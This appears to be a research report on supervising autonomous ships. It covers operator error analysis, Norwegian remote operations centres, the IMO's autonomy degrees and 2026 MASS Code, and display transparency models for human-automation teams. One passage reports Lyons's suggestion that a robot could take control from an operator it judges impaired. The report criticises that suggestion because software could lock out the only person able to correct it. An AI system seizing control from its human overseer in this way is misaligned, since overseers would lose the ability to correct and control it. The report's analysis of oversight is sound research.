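Zhang and colleagues found that unsafe human control actions concentrate in the handover between software and operator and in the operator's actions during an emergency. An unsafe control action is a command, or a failure to give one, that could lead to an accident in a particular situation. A turn to starboard may be right in one encounter and dangerous in another, so the analyst has to specify the situation as well as the action.

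System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a common way to find these actions. For each command an operator can give, the analyst works through a fixed set of questions about whether the operator could fail to give it when the ship needs it, give it without need, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, continue it too long, or give it with the wrong value. For the command that takes control from the software, the answers include never taking over, taking over when the software was working adequately, and taking over halfway through a turn the ship is making.

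Analysts using a version called STPA-Cog also look for the reasons the operator might make each mistake. They use a model of the operator's thinking that separates taking in information, diagnosing and deciding, carrying out the action, and working with the rest of the crew. If the operator takes over too late, the alert may have been unreadable, or the operator may have misjudged the other ship's course. The operator may also have decided correctly but pressed the wrong control, or two people in the ROC may each have thought the other was in charge. A clearer display could help with the first two causes but would do little to prevent a misunderstanding about who was in charge.

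During remote supervision, the operator's only command is to change the mode. During remote control, the operator must choose a manoeuvre and carry it out with the rudder and engines, which creates more opportunities for error. One analysis covered by Zhang and colleagues found about 51 per cent more ways for decision-making to go wrong in remote control than in remote supervision.

That figure counts possible errors and does not measure how often operators would make them. A mode with more commands will also produce a longer list. STPA is attractive for autonomous ships because it does not need a large record of past accidents, but without such a record it is hard to check whether the analysts have found the most important errors.

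Remote control has the longer list of possible errors, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, more than three times as many sessions ended in a collision before the takeover as after it. For that ferry, at least, an earlier warning would probably have prevented more collisions than better steering controls would have.

### Who watches the ships in 2026

The best-known autonomous cargo ship, *Yara Birkeland*, is an electric container vessel that carries fertiliser 11 nautical miles from a factory in Porsgrunn, Norway, to the port of Brevik. Yara, the fertiliser company, says the ship completed its first fully autonomous voyage under human supervision in March 2023. A year later, three people were still on board to supervise it, for regulatory reasons. Kongsberg says the ship started with a crew of five.

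Massterly, a joint venture between Kongsberg and the shipping group Wilhelmsen, monitors *Yara Birkeland* from a ROC in Horten. From the same centre, it also monitors *Marit* and *Therese*, two electric cargo vessels that cross the Oslofjord for the grocery wholesaler ASKO. Massterly has been moving jobs ashore one at a time, starting with the chief engineer's. According to Kongsberg, the chief engineer can monitor and control the power supply, ballast water and deck machinery of all three ships from a desk. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that the project received approval to operate one ship this way in July 2025 and two in October, and began a trial with three in February 2026.

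By June 2026, according to SINTEF, all three ships were sailing without a chief engineer on board. *Marit* was awaiting final approval to sail without a crew and still carried two people, who could take control if necessary. The next step is approval to move the navigator ashore, and after that the captain.

Some smaller vessels sail without a crew. For example, people on shore operate *Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre vessel that maps and inspects the seabed. Japan has tested larger ships with crews still aboard. In early 2022, the Nippon Foundation's MEGURI2040 programme tried autonomous navigation on several vessels, including the 222-metre car ferry *Soleil*. Norway's public roads authority requires new ferries for the Lavik–Oppedal crossing, planned for autumn 2026, to run with minimal human intervention.

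The Horten centre's progress is stronger evidence about supervising machinery than about avoiding collisions. A chief engineer already spends much of the working day monitoring systems, and moving that job ashore leaves the bridge crew aboard to watch the traffic. SINTEF and its partners demonstrated managing several ships as one fleet in the Oslofjord in late May 2026, but a short demonstration cannot measure how often operators would miss a rare failure.

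The bridge crews also help the person ashore. During the first shift with three ships, ROC technician Kenneth Vestly coordinated with the teams on board. He told WorkBoat365 that good tools helped, but that talking with the crew made the arrangement work. Once the navigator and captain move ashore, he will have no one on board to ask.

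## How did the IMO classify ship autonomy in 2018, and what do its rules now require?

International shipping rules were written for ships with a crew on board. They refer to watches and alarms on the bridge and to sailors fighting fires, so it is unclear how far an operator on shore can replace the crew. Most of these rules come from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. Its member states negotiate treaties, and each state enforces them on the ships registered under its flag. In 2018, the IMO began to examine which treaties hindered autonomous ships, and in May 2026 it adopted a safety code for such ships.

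### The four degrees

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee started a "regulatory scoping exercise" at its 99th session in May 2018 to find out how IMO treaties and codes could cover the safe, secure and environmentally sound operation of autonomous ships. For the exercise, IMO (2018) defined a Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship (MASS) as one that, "to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction".

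Almost any ship with an autopilot meets that definition to some degree, so the committee also distinguished four degrees of autonomy. It endorsed a preliminary version in May (IMO, 2018) and approved the framework and method for the exercise at its 100th session (IMO, *Maritime Safety Committee (MSC), 100th session, 3-7 December 2018*, 2018).

| Degree | The IMO's title | Where the people are | What they supervise |
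|---|---|---|---|
| One | Ship with automated processes and decision support | On board | Automated operations, though not all the time |
| Two | Remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board | At another location and on board | The remote operator runs the ship, and the seafarers can take over |
| Three | Remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board | At another location only | The remote operator runs the ship, with no backup on board |
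| Four | Fully autonomous ship | Not specified | Not specified |

Under degree one, seafarers are on board "to operate and control shipboard systems and functions", some of which may be automated. In December, the committee added that automated operations may "at times be unsupervised but with seafarers on board ready to take control". With this addition, degree one describes the crews of the automated Norwegian ferries.

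A ship of degree two or three "is controlled and operated from another location". A degree two ship also has seafarers "available on board to take control", but a degree three ship has no seafarers on board. The IMO defines a degree four ship as one whose operating system is "able to make decisions and determine actions by itself", without mentioning people on board or ashore.

For each degree of autonomy, the committee then checked whether each provision in its treaties and codes would prevent MASS operations, permit them without change, permit them but need amending or clarifying, or not apply to them. Baird Maritime's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee completes regulatory scoping exercise covering autonomous ships* lists the instruments, which range from the COLREGs to conventions on containers, tonnage measurement and search and rescue.

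The COLREGs, for example, require every vessel to keep a proper look-out by sight and hearing. A degree one ship can comply in the usual way. For degree three, regulators have to decide whether an operator ashore can keep a proper look-out through cameras and microphones, and for degree four, whether a look-out needs a person.

### Ships that don't fit

Each degree describes a whole ship, so the degrees fit poorly when a ship's functions are controlled in different ways. When *Yara Birkeland* sails with its chief engineer in Horten, someone ashore controls the machinery while navigators on board look after the bridge. The machinery fits degree two and the bridge fits degree one, so neither degree describes the whole ship.

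A ship's degree of autonomy can also change during a voyage. It may sail itself across open water and then have an operator ashore steer it into port. In 2018 the IMO noted that a ship could operate at more than one degree during a single voyage. This accounts for changes over time, but not for a ship like *Yara Birkeland*, whose functions have different degrees of autonomy at the same moment.

The scale also has no good place for a supervisor ashore who watches a ship whose software makes the decisions. Degree three doesn't fit because the software operates the ship and the supervisor steps in only when needed. Degree four is closer, but it doesn't distinguish a ship that someone watches constantly from one that nobody watches. The problem arises because a single scale covers both who makes the decisions and whether anyone is on board.

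The IMO created the degrees to sort treaties, not to design ships or control rooms, and said they were identified "for the purpose of the scoping exercise". They are adequate for that purpose, since a lawyer checking a firefighting rule mainly needs to know whether anyone is on board to fight the fire. But they have stayed in use beyond it. In May 2026, MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships* still described MASS as ranging from automation with a crew on board, through remote control with or without a crew, to full autonomy.

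In 2018, DNV, a Norwegian classification society (a company that checks ships against technical standards), published a guideline with a five-level scale for individual navigation functions. At the first level, a person performs the function manually, and at the second, software supports the person's decision. At the third, the software can act once a person has acknowledged the action. At the fourth, it acts by itself but a person can override it, and at the fifth, a person normally cannot intervene. The supervisor ashore who had no place in the IMO's scheme belongs at the fourth level. DNV's scale also separates approving a plan in advance (level three) from interrupting one under way (level four), a distinction the IMO's degrees do not capture.

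### The result of the exercise

The committee completed the exercise in May 2021 and published the outcome as circular MSC.1/Circ.1638. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* lists several potential gaps that recurred across the safety treaties, in provisions on manual operations, bridge alarms, crew work such as firefighting and securing cargo, watchkeeping, and the information a ship must have on board. The committee gave high priority to the meaning of "master" and "crew" on ships of degrees three and four, and also asked whether a remote operator is a seafarer.

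The committee preferred a single new instrument because amending every treaty separately would have been slow and could have produced inconsistent rules. IMO suggested that the instrument might be a "MASS Code" suitable for all four degrees of autonomy. The degrees, which were designed for sorting existing rules, were by then influencing the plan for new ones.

### A code for functions

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, adopted as resolution MSC.595(111), keeps the 2018 definition of MASS word for word but does not use the four degrees of autonomy. It adds that a ship is a MASS only if it has autonomous or remotely operated technology that augments or replaces functions the crew would otherwise perform, so more automation alone does not qualify it.

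The Code applies to cargo ships covered by chapter I of SOLAS, the 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026), these are ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. SOLAS generally covers only international voyages, but *Yara Birkeland* and the two ASKO vessels sail between Norwegian ports, and the Norwegian ferries carry passengers. None of these ships clearly falls under the Code, although Norway could choose to apply the same standards to them.

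For ships that do fall under it, the applicant has to describe each "mode of operation", meaning whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated and whether anyone is on board. The description covers who performs each function, who supervises it and where they are. The answers can change with the phase of the voyage, and the record attached to the ship's certificate has a table for them. An uncrewed cargo ship's table might include these invented entries:

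| Voyage phase | Function | Performed by | Supervised by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving port | Collision avoidance | Remote operator, ashore | Master, ashore |
| Open sea | Collision avoidance | Software, on board | Remote operator, ashore |
| Open sea | Stability monitoring | Software, on board | Separate software, on board |

The second entry is the arrangement that fell between degrees three and four. The third is possible because the Code defines an agent as a human or software that performs or supervises control actions. This definition is broader than the one used elsewhere in this report.

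A control action means acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or implementing an action. The human factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into these four stages in 2000. The definition of situational awareness similarly follows Endsley's three levels.

The four stages matter because "autonomous collision avoidance" could mean software that detects and analyses traffic but leaves the decision to a navigator, or software that also decides and steers. The certificate's table has no column for the stages, but applicants must also submit a task allocation summary that focuses on the control actions. The summary should allow the Administration, the maritime authority of the ship's flag state, to evaluate the operators' expected workload and "their cognitive support". It may be the most useful approval document for research on displays, because an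 applicant would have to show there how the interface helps the operator think.

### Oversight and taking control

Under paragraph 8.7, crew and remote operators responsible for managing the ship's operations should be able to understand and interpret the information the system provides, supervise the system, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override it if required. Because operating without any human interaction has limitations, they should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome of the task.

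This standard is demanding, and some participants in Cheng and colleagues' ferry simulator did not meet it. An operator who inspects six ships in turn can hardly be ready to take over all of them at any moment. A company could meet the standard more credibly by limiting the number of ships per operator, or by ensuring each ship has a safe response that gives the operator time to catch up.

The Code provides for such responses, which it calls fallback states. Every MASS has an "operational envelope" describing its capabilities and limitations, and each of its systems has an "operational design domain", the range of conditions in which it can work as intended. If the radar fails in clear weather and the ship's design allows it to continue safely with cameras, the Code treats this as a degraded state. If fog then takes the ship outside its envelope, it should enter a predefined fallback state,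 which might mean stopping or holding position. The approval process should show that this does not create an intolerable risk, as it might if the ship stopped in a busy channel.

Under paragraph 16.5, the means of override should be simple to use, independent of the system they override and able to give the operator control immediately. Without that independence, a fault in the navigation software could disable the override. Paragraph 18.2.5 adds that two locations must not be able to control the ship at the same time, that both the remote operations centre and the ship should clearly indicate which location has control, and that a transfer must not cause any loss of control. A comparable rule for UAVs would have applied to the Predator B whose engine stopped when the pilot changed consoles.

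An operator can have immediate control without yet understanding the situation, so paragraph 8.7.4 calls for "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness, assume responsibility and exercise direct or supervisory control.

Under the Code, the navigation system should not use or modify a voyage plan until the master has approved it and verified that it is correct. The Code has no such approval step for collision avoidance. The software's decisions should be timely, based on a risk assessment and within safe operating limits, and its actions should not create another intolerable danger. The system should alert the master when circumstances require a deviation from the plan, but it is unclear whether a temporary turn around another ship counts as a modification that needs approval. If it does not, the operator can only interrupt the turn, and must learn about it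 in time to do so.

### Transparency for operators and for auditors

Paragraph 9.13, "Transparency", states in one sentence that designers should keep the system's operations and decision-making processes transparent. Paragraph 10.4 goes further and calls for software to be transparent and explainable throughout its operational life and for all decision-making processes. The stated purpose is to give relevant personnel an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, with auditable methods, data sources and design documents.

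Much of this information is for auditors, engineers and people in training. A navigator who wants to know why the ship is about to turn needs a live display, because even a thorough manual on how the software weighs collision risks might not help.

Paragraph 10.7 comes closer to requiring one, although its heading is "Controllability". Under it, operators should receive accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information. They should be able to verify the system's behaviour at any time using "timely indicators of task status", and get understandable feedback when they act. Paragraph 16.4.2 also requires a way to make the navigation system's information and "all analysis" accessible "as necessary".

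The provisions cover some parts of transparency better than others:

| What the operator may need to see | Closest provision | What it leaves to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| What the software perceives | Access to the information obtained (16.4.2) | Whether it is always visible or only on request |
| What the software is doing | Indicators of task status (10.7) | What counts as a task, and how much detail to show |
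| What it intends to do | Progress against the voyage plan (16.4.4) | Whether to show an evasive turn before it starts |
| What it expects to happen | Access to the analysis, including predictions (16.4.2) | Which predictions to show, and how uncertain they are |
| Why it chose an action | Explainable decision-making (10.4) | Whether the reasons reach the operator in time |

Paragraph 18.2.4 lists what remote operators should know: the state of the communications link, which systems they can control, where control currently lies, and when conditions on the ship or in the centre depart from the operational envelope. They should also be able to monitor equipment. This would help an operator discover that a link is failing or an engine is overheating. The list does not specifically include the software's next manoeuvre, so a centre could follow it and still leave its operators to infer what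 the ship will do from changes in its heading.

### Alerts from several ships

Chapter 13 covers alerts, the main safeguard for an operator who cannot watch every ship continuously. Where practicable, one situation should produce no more than one alert, and the system should keep the total number of alerts low, especially high-priority ones. Each alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and choose an action. A sound should direct the operator to the station responsible for the relevant function, where the operator can request the cause. For example, if the software detects a dangerous target, the alarm should appear at the station that handles collision avoidance.

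Autonomous ships also need alerts about the software's limits. The system should warn when a critical function has left its design domain or is about to, and when the ship detects that it needs to enter a fallback state, enters one, or cannot enter one. An early warning would help an operator in the ferry experiment, where the software could deal with only one boat on a collision course. But the system can give this warning only if the software detects that it has reached its limit. If the software classifies a small boat as a wave, it may calculate that it is well within its domain and give no warning.

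A station that presents alerts for several ships should organise the alerts by ship and let the operator delegate those for selected ships to another station. Abnormal situations that concern more than one ship should always count as alarms. These provisions fit SINTEF's plan to pass one ship to a second shore crew when two ships need help at once.

A remote operator should, though, have enough time to gain situational awareness and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre before taking responsibility for a watch. A second crew called in during an emergency may not get that time, so a centre that relies on delegation would need someone already following the ship's progress.

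### One master at a time

The scoping exercise had left open who the master of an uncrewed ship would be. Under the Code, the master is always a human, who is responsible for safe operation in every mode and must have the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but if anyone is on board, crew or otherwise, the master should be on board too. Massterly's plan to move the captain ashore last would fit this provision.

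Several masters can take turns during one voyage, but only one is responsible at a time. This would reduce the risk that two people in a centre each believe the other is in charge. Under the Code, a company's safety management system should also maintain the master's "overriding authority". This is relevant to Aalberg's concern about captains losing their independence, although a written principle won't help much if the company discourages captains from using that authority.

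The Code allows each ship only one master at a time but does not limit how many ships a master can have. A centre that runs several ships needs a minimum manning document for each ship and a plan for sharing the watches, which every flag state involved must approve. If a centre with approval for one ship adds a second, the Administration may need to review the assumptions behind the original approval. The number of ships per person is therefore considered separately for each application, as with delivery drones in the United States.

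### Goals without measurements

The Code does not prescribe a display layout, require a test of whether operators understand what they see, or specify how long "ample time" is. Under the Code, remote operators should help validate the system in real-case scenarios before certification to ensure that it is practical to use, but there is no pass mark, such as a proportion of takeovers that must succeed.

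There are good reasons to avoid fixed figures. The Code is meant to be technology-neutral and sets goals so that it can cover many kinds of ship. Sixty seconds might be more than enough for a small ferry in a canal but far too short for a loaded tanker. A compulsory display could also keep a poor design in use long after researchers had found a better one.

Two flag states could interpret "ample" and "sufficient" very differently and both claim to follow the Code. They could narrow the difference without setting a universal figure by asking every applicant for the same kind of evidence. An applicant might show how long operators take to identify a fault with the proposed display, how many choose a safe response, and how much time they have to act given the ship's manoeuvring limits. Asking operators during the test what the software was doing would show whether they had understood the situation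 or had simply pressed the right button.

Saudi Arabia proposed adding human-automation interaction to the Code, but IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that the committee preferred to consider this after adopting the Code. The committee also decided to introduce general training provisions now, guidance later and mandatory standards last.

### From voluntary to mandatory

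The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory, and its provisions use the word "should". A flag state can still use it to certify ships, and IMO (2026) describes the voluntary period as a chance for member states to test it.

The IMO plans to collect experience first and then write a binding version under a new chapter of SOLAS. Work on the mandatory code is due to begin in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called the 2032 date unrealistic and suggested 2036. According to the IMO, the committee's working group agreed that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 adoption target, which it may revisit. The delegations' doubts seem reasonable, since the IMO had earlier aimed for a mandatory code to be in force by 2028.

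The first delay came in May 2026, when the working group ran out of time to discuss a framework for the "experience-building phase", in which states will report how the Code works in practice. The committee postponed the framework to its 112th session in December 2026, along with a reporting template, specifications for a data repository and detailed requests to other IMO bodies.

The template matters most for supervision. If states report only accidents and equipment failures, they will miss cases where an operator accepted a dangerous manoeuvre that happened to end safely. To learn how much time is ample, the IMO would also need records of both successful and failed takeovers, including how long the operator had and what the display showed.

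## What information does a supervisor need?

Under the IMO's Code, operators should have "sufficient" information, but designers have to work out what that means. Researchers have proposed several models to help, each of which sorts the information a display could show into levels or stages. A hypothetical encounter between two ships makes the models easier to compare.

A navigator in a ROC is supervising an autonomous cargo ship that is heading north at 12 knots. A tanker 4 nautical miles ahead and 4 to starboard is heading west at the same speed, so the ships will collide in 20 minutes if neither changes course. The cargo ship must give way because the tanker is to starboard. Its software plans to turn 40 degrees to starboard and pass behind the tanker, but not for another five minutes, because a fishing boat is in the way.

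The ship's closest point of approach (CPA) to the tanker would be about 1.5 nautical miles if it waits and 1.9 if it doesn't, ignoring the time it takes to turn. *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS* (Porathe, 2019) quotes a guideline of 2 miles in the open sea and 1 mile in restricted waters from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners. The navigator therefore has good reason to ask why the ship is waiting.

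### The SAT model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army, proposed the SAT model. The model takes Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which describe what an operator knows, and adapts them to describe what the agent shows.

At level 1, the agent shows its current state, its goals and the action it proposes. One prototype control station for uncrewed vehicles, for example, draws possible routes as dashed lines, which become solid when the operator confirms the plan. At level 2, the agent shows its reasoning and the constraints it took into account. A map might show the vehicle that can reach a target soonest as the largest icon and fade those without the right equipment, so the operator can see why the agent didn't choose the nearest vehicle. At level 3, the agent shows what it expects to happen, how likely the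 plan is to succeed and how uncertain the forecast is.

Unlike Endsley's levels, the SAT levels do not have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues give the example of an operator who is short of time and may need only levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and the expected outcome. For the crossing, that would be the turn and the 1.5-mile CPA. But leaving out level 2 is risky, because the navigator wouldn't know about the fishing boat and might order the turn at once to gain the extra distance.

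The model is meant to help operators rely on the agent appropriately, so a more transparent display will not always increase trust. If the display shows that the agent is unreliable, the operator should trust the agent less.

### Where uncertainty belongs

The SAT model puts uncertainty at level 3, where it means doubt about a forecast. In the crossing, the software estimates the tanker's speed at 12 knots. If the true speed is 11 knots, the CPA will be about 1.3 nautical miles; if it is 13 knots, the CPA will be about 1.6. The display could show this spread of CPAs.

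But the software may also be unsure about the present, for example whether a radar echo is a fishing boat or a buoy. The 2014 report doesn't assign this kind of uncertainty to a single level. In one of its examples, a ground robot reports at level 2 that it doesn't know where it could shelter from enemy fire. In another, an out-of-date weather report comes under level 3.

The National Academies describe a finer division of uncertainty, which Endsley and a co-author published in 2012. A system can be uncertain about its data, about what the data mean, about what will happen next, and about whether the chosen action will work. This division is more useful to a designer because the navigator can respond differently to each kind of uncertainty. A camera may show whether the echo is a boat, while a radio call to the tanker may confirm whether it will hold its speed.

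Researchers disagree about how to display uncertainty. Chen and colleagues reviewed the experiments and cautiously recommended ranges and graphics over numerical probabilities, which people often misjudge. A rise in the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the same rise expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks fivefold. They also advised military designers to show the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people reason less well about losses. That advice is poorly suited to collision avoidance, because a supervisor who sees a 97 per cent chance of success may overlook the 3 per cent chance of hitting a tanker. Showing a range of distances avoids having to choose between the chance of success and the chance of failure.

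### Adding the operator and the team

The original SAT model covers only what the agent tells the operator. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) extends it so that the operator also informs the agent. In the paper's example, an agent reveals that its plan accounts for three constraints. The operator knows from other sources that one of them is unimportant and tells the agent to ignore it.

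The same could happen in the crossing. Suppose the fishing boat's skipper radios that he is leaving, and the navigator removes the boat from the software's list of obstacles. The software could then turn immediately and increase the CPA to 1.9 nautical miles. The navigator would know to do this only if the display had already shown that the software was waiting because of the fishing boat, and the turn is safe only if the navigator is right about the boat. The software should therefore show the revised plan and its expected result before carrying it out.

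In the 2018 version, the agent's plan, reasoning and forecast also affect one another continuously, so a display has to keep all three consistent. If it redraws the track after a change of plan but still shows the old closest point of approach (CPA), the navigator may approve the new manoeuvre based on the CPA for the previous one.

Lyons had already included the operator in 2013. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence department, summarises his account as six "models", or bodies of knowledge that people and robots need to share:

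| Lyons's model | What it covers | In the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Why the designers built the system and how it pursues that purpose | It avoids collisions by following the COLREGs |
| Task | Present goal, progress, abilities and likely errors | Giving way to the tanker |
| Analytical | How the system reaches its decisions | How it weighs a turn against slowing down |
| Environmental | What the system senses around it, including limits on time | Tanker, fishing boat, 20 minutes to collision |
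| Teamwork | Who is responsible for what, and how autonomous the system is at the moment | The software will turn unless the navigator objects |
| Human state | The operator's fatigue, stress and workload | The navigator has not touched the controls for half an hour |

The task, analytical and environmental models overlap heavily with SAT levels 1 and 2. The intentional model adds the system's purpose, including whether and when it might override a human order. A navigator should learn this in training, because reading it during an encounter would waste time. Information from the teamwork model should be on the screen, because a navigator who thinks the software is waiting for approval may not realise that the turn will start without it.

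The human state model is harder to apply. Lyons suggested that a robot could take control if the operator's condition endangered safety. This conflicts with the IMO's Code, under which the override should give the operator control immediately. An attentive navigator may leave the controls alone because everything is going well, and software that misclassified this as fatigue could lock out the only person able to correct it.

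### Four stages, and the same encounter on two models

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens devised their four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) to help designers decide which parts of a task to automate, and how far. Designers can also use the stages to organise a display, since each stage produces something the operator could see. For instance, van de Merwe and colleagues built their ship displays around the stages, starting with the decision and working backwards.

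A screen for the crossing might contain the following items, sorted here by both models:

| On the screen | SAT level | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tanker on radar, fishing boat on camera | 1 | Acquiring |
| Collision in 20 minutes on present courses | 3 | Analysing |
| Tanker to starboard, so give way | 2 | Analysing |
| Fishing boat blocks an immediate turn | 2 | Analysing |
| Slowing down rejected, because the tanker's crew might not notice it | 2 | Deciding |
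| Turn 40 degrees to starboard in 5 minutes | 1 | Deciding |
| Expected CPA 1.5 nautical miles, range 1.3 to 1.6 | 3 | Analysing |
| Rudder over, heading changing | 1 | Acting |

Every item fits into both models, so complete displays based on either would look much the same, but partial displays would differ. With only SAT level 1, the navigator would see the two vessels and the planned turn but not why the ship was waiting. A display limited to the decision stage would include the turn and the rejected alternative but omit the expected CPA.

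The four stages are better than the SAT levels for locating a fault. If the fishing boat is missing from the screen, the error is in acquiring information. If the boat is there but its course is wrong, the error is in the analysis. SAT level 1 groups the detected vessels with the planned turn, although the first is the software's estimate of its surroundings and the second is a decision about what to do.

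The SAT model is better for judging whether a plan will work, because it has a separate level for forecasts. The four stages include forecasts under analysis and have no specific place for uncertainty or the system's goals. Lyons's account, as Bhaskara summarises it, covers goals but has no separate place for the expected outcome of an action.

None of the three explicitly includes how long the navigator has to intervene, although the time limits in Lyons's environmental model come close. In the crossing, each minute of delay reduces the CPA that the planned turn would achieve by about 0.1 nautical miles. After about nine and a half minutes, a 40-degree turn would no longer keep the ships a mile apart. A navigator who can see that deadline knows whether there is time to check the camera first.

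The models also can't help directly with a vessel the software has missed, because the software can't display it. But if the software marks every vessel it has detected, the navigator can compare the marks with the camera picture and notice any vessel that isn't marked.

### Before the turn and after it

SAT level 2 counts the system's reasons as part of transparency. *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (Endsley, 2023) separates transparency from explainable AI, mainly by time. Transparency covers what the system is doing now and will do next, and directly supports situation awareness. Explainable AI mostly covers what the system did, and mainly helps improve the person's mental model (their understanding of how the system works).

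On this view, the planned track and the expected CPA count as transparency. A replay after the watch that explains why the ship held its course for five minutes is explainability. The replay comes too late to help in this encounter, but it makes the navigator less likely to mistake the wait for a fault the next time the ship holds its course near a fishing boat.

The on-screen message that the fishing boat blocks an immediate turn falls between the two, since it gives a reason but appears before the action. The National Academies, whose distinction is nearly the same as Endsley's, allow for explanations that anticipate a question and arrive with or before a decision. The distinction therefore works better as advice about timing than as a rule about content. The live display can include a reason of a few words, and the full account can come later.

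Endsley also says people need to be aware of the task, the agent and the team. In the crossing, these are the traffic, the software and the division of work between software and navigator. A display that explains the software very well can still hide the traffic behind its panels.

When to give supervisors information is more contentious if the software learns or is updated often. According to the National Academies, some researchers think such systems need better live displays because operators' mental models will be out of date. Others think people in demanding military operations will be too busy to assess the system, so they must learn about it mainly through training, briefings and debriefings. Each position is plausible for some encounters. The navigator in the crossing has several minutes to read a short reason, but some participants in the canal-ferry experiment had less time than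 that to avoid a collision.

### What "more transparent" can mean

Suppose the navigator's screen shows only the planned turn and the expected closest point of approach (CPA) as a number. To make the screen more transparent, one researcher might add the vessels the software has detected, another the reason for the wait, and a third the range of possible CPAs. A fourth might add no information but redraw the CPA as a circle around the tanker. All four could report testing "higher transparency", but they would have tested different things.

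The experiments that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues reviewed differ in whether they tested uncertainty separately. In a study of a robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad, each display added one SAT level, and a fourth display added uncertainty. Mercado and colleagues, who tested an agent that plans missions for several uncrewed vehicles, combined projections and uncertainty in their top level, so their results can't show which of the two made a difference.

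Stowers and colleagues repeated that experiment with uncertainty as a separate step, but they also changed the presentation. The first experiment used text, a pie chart and the vehicles' appearance on the map. The second moved most of this information below the map and showed much of it on sliding bars. Any difference between the two experiments' results could come from the content or the layout.

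In tests of RoboLeader, an agent that recommends routes for a convoy, "medium transparency" meant giving a reason for the recommendation, such as dense fog ahead. "High transparency" added how long ago the fog was reported, such as one hour. This extra information was ambiguous because the fog could have cleared or thickened since then, so participants had to work out for themselves what it implied.

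Bhaskara compared five studies of this kind and found inconsistent effects on trust and on how usable people thought the system was. Some of the inconsistency may come from the studies using "transparency" to mean different things, which also makes it hard to conclude from them whether transparency works in general. A designer can learn more from what each study added to the screen than from whether it labelled the transparency low, medium or high.

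### People who are not supervising

Accident investigators also need information from the agent, but they have weeks to examine it. If the cargo ship hit the fishing boat, they would want to know what the sensors recorded, how the software classified the boat, which manoeuvres it rejected and which version of the software was running. They would also need a record of what the navigator's screen showed at each moment, to tell whether the navigator ignored a warning or never received one. Showing all of this on the live display would make the planned turn hard to find.

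The officer on the tanker, by contrast, has little time and cannot see the navigator's screen. Porathe, a researcher at NTNU, argues that an autonomous ship must therefore be transparent to the vessels around it. Its software might predict a close encounter hours before a human officer would, and turn the ship so early that nobody nearby can understand why.

One proposal is for an autonomous ship to show other crews that software is navigating, what the software has detected and what it intends to do. An "A" could mark the ship on other vessels' electronic charts and radar screens, and a purple light on its mast could identify it at night. Other crews could check an online chart of the vessels the software has detected to see whether theirs is missing. The ship could also send its planned route over AIS, the radio system large ships use to broadcast their position.

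To show why intentions matter, Porathe describes a collision in the English Channel between a bulk carrier and the *St. Germain*, a ferry sailing from Dunkirk to Dover. The bulk carrier's pilot recognised the ferry on radar and assumed that it would cross ahead of him. He applied the rule for a crossing and began to give way with a series of small turns to starboard. But the ferry's captain meant to turn to port and run down the outside of the traffic lanes to find a clearer place to cross. The ferry kept turning, and the ships collided.

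Porathe himself raises the main objection, that following the COLREGs should be enough. A ship that always obeys the rules is predictable, perhaps more so than one with a human crew, so other mariners don't need to know who or what is steering.

He replies that the rules leave too much to judgement. They require a give-way vessel to take "early and substantial" action, without specifying a distance or an angle. In restricted visibility, both ships must act to avoid a collision, so there is no stand-on vessel. If the software classifies visibility as good from its sensor data while the tanker's officer sees fog, the two ships will follow different rules, and each will appear to be breaking the rules the other is following.

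The crossing supports Porathe's point about intentions. For five minutes, the tanker's officer sees that the cargo ship, the give-way vessel, is not giving way, and may conclude that the COLREGs now allow the tanker to act. If the officer slowed the tanker to 6 knots just as the cargo ship turned to pass behind it, the CPA would fall from 1.5 nautical miles to about 0.8. If the tanker's screen showed the cargo ship's planned track, the officer would know to hold course and speed.

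The objection is stronger against the purple light. The officer would learn from it that software is navigating, but not when the ship will turn, and some crews might take more risks around a ship they expect to always give way.

There is also little evidence yet that sharing routes prevents collisions. Porathe cites a simulator study in which 11 professionals, including bridge officers, pilots and traffic controllers, tried it in the Humber Estuary in England. Their feedback was positive overall, but it does not show that sharing routes made their manoeuvres safer. Sharing routes over AIS would not reach some of the people most at risk. Porathe notes that the waters where *Yara Birkeland* was due to sail fill with small leisure craft and kayaks in summer, and a kayaker is unlikely to have a screen to see the route on.

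## Do transparent displays help operators of several uncrewed vehicles?

In most experiments on this question, a participant plays the operator of a mixed team of vehicles in the air, on the ground and on the water. For each mission, an agent recommends one plan and offers a second as a backup, and the participant chooses between them. The researchers know which plan is better, so they can count how often participants accept good advice and reject bad advice. They compare these counts across displays that show more or less of the agent's reasoning.

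### The first two experiments

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) became a model for later studies. Participants directed six simulated vehicles (two aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats) on missions from a simulated commander. They completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first plan was the wrong choice because the agent lacked information the participant had, such as new intelligence or a change in what the commander wanted.

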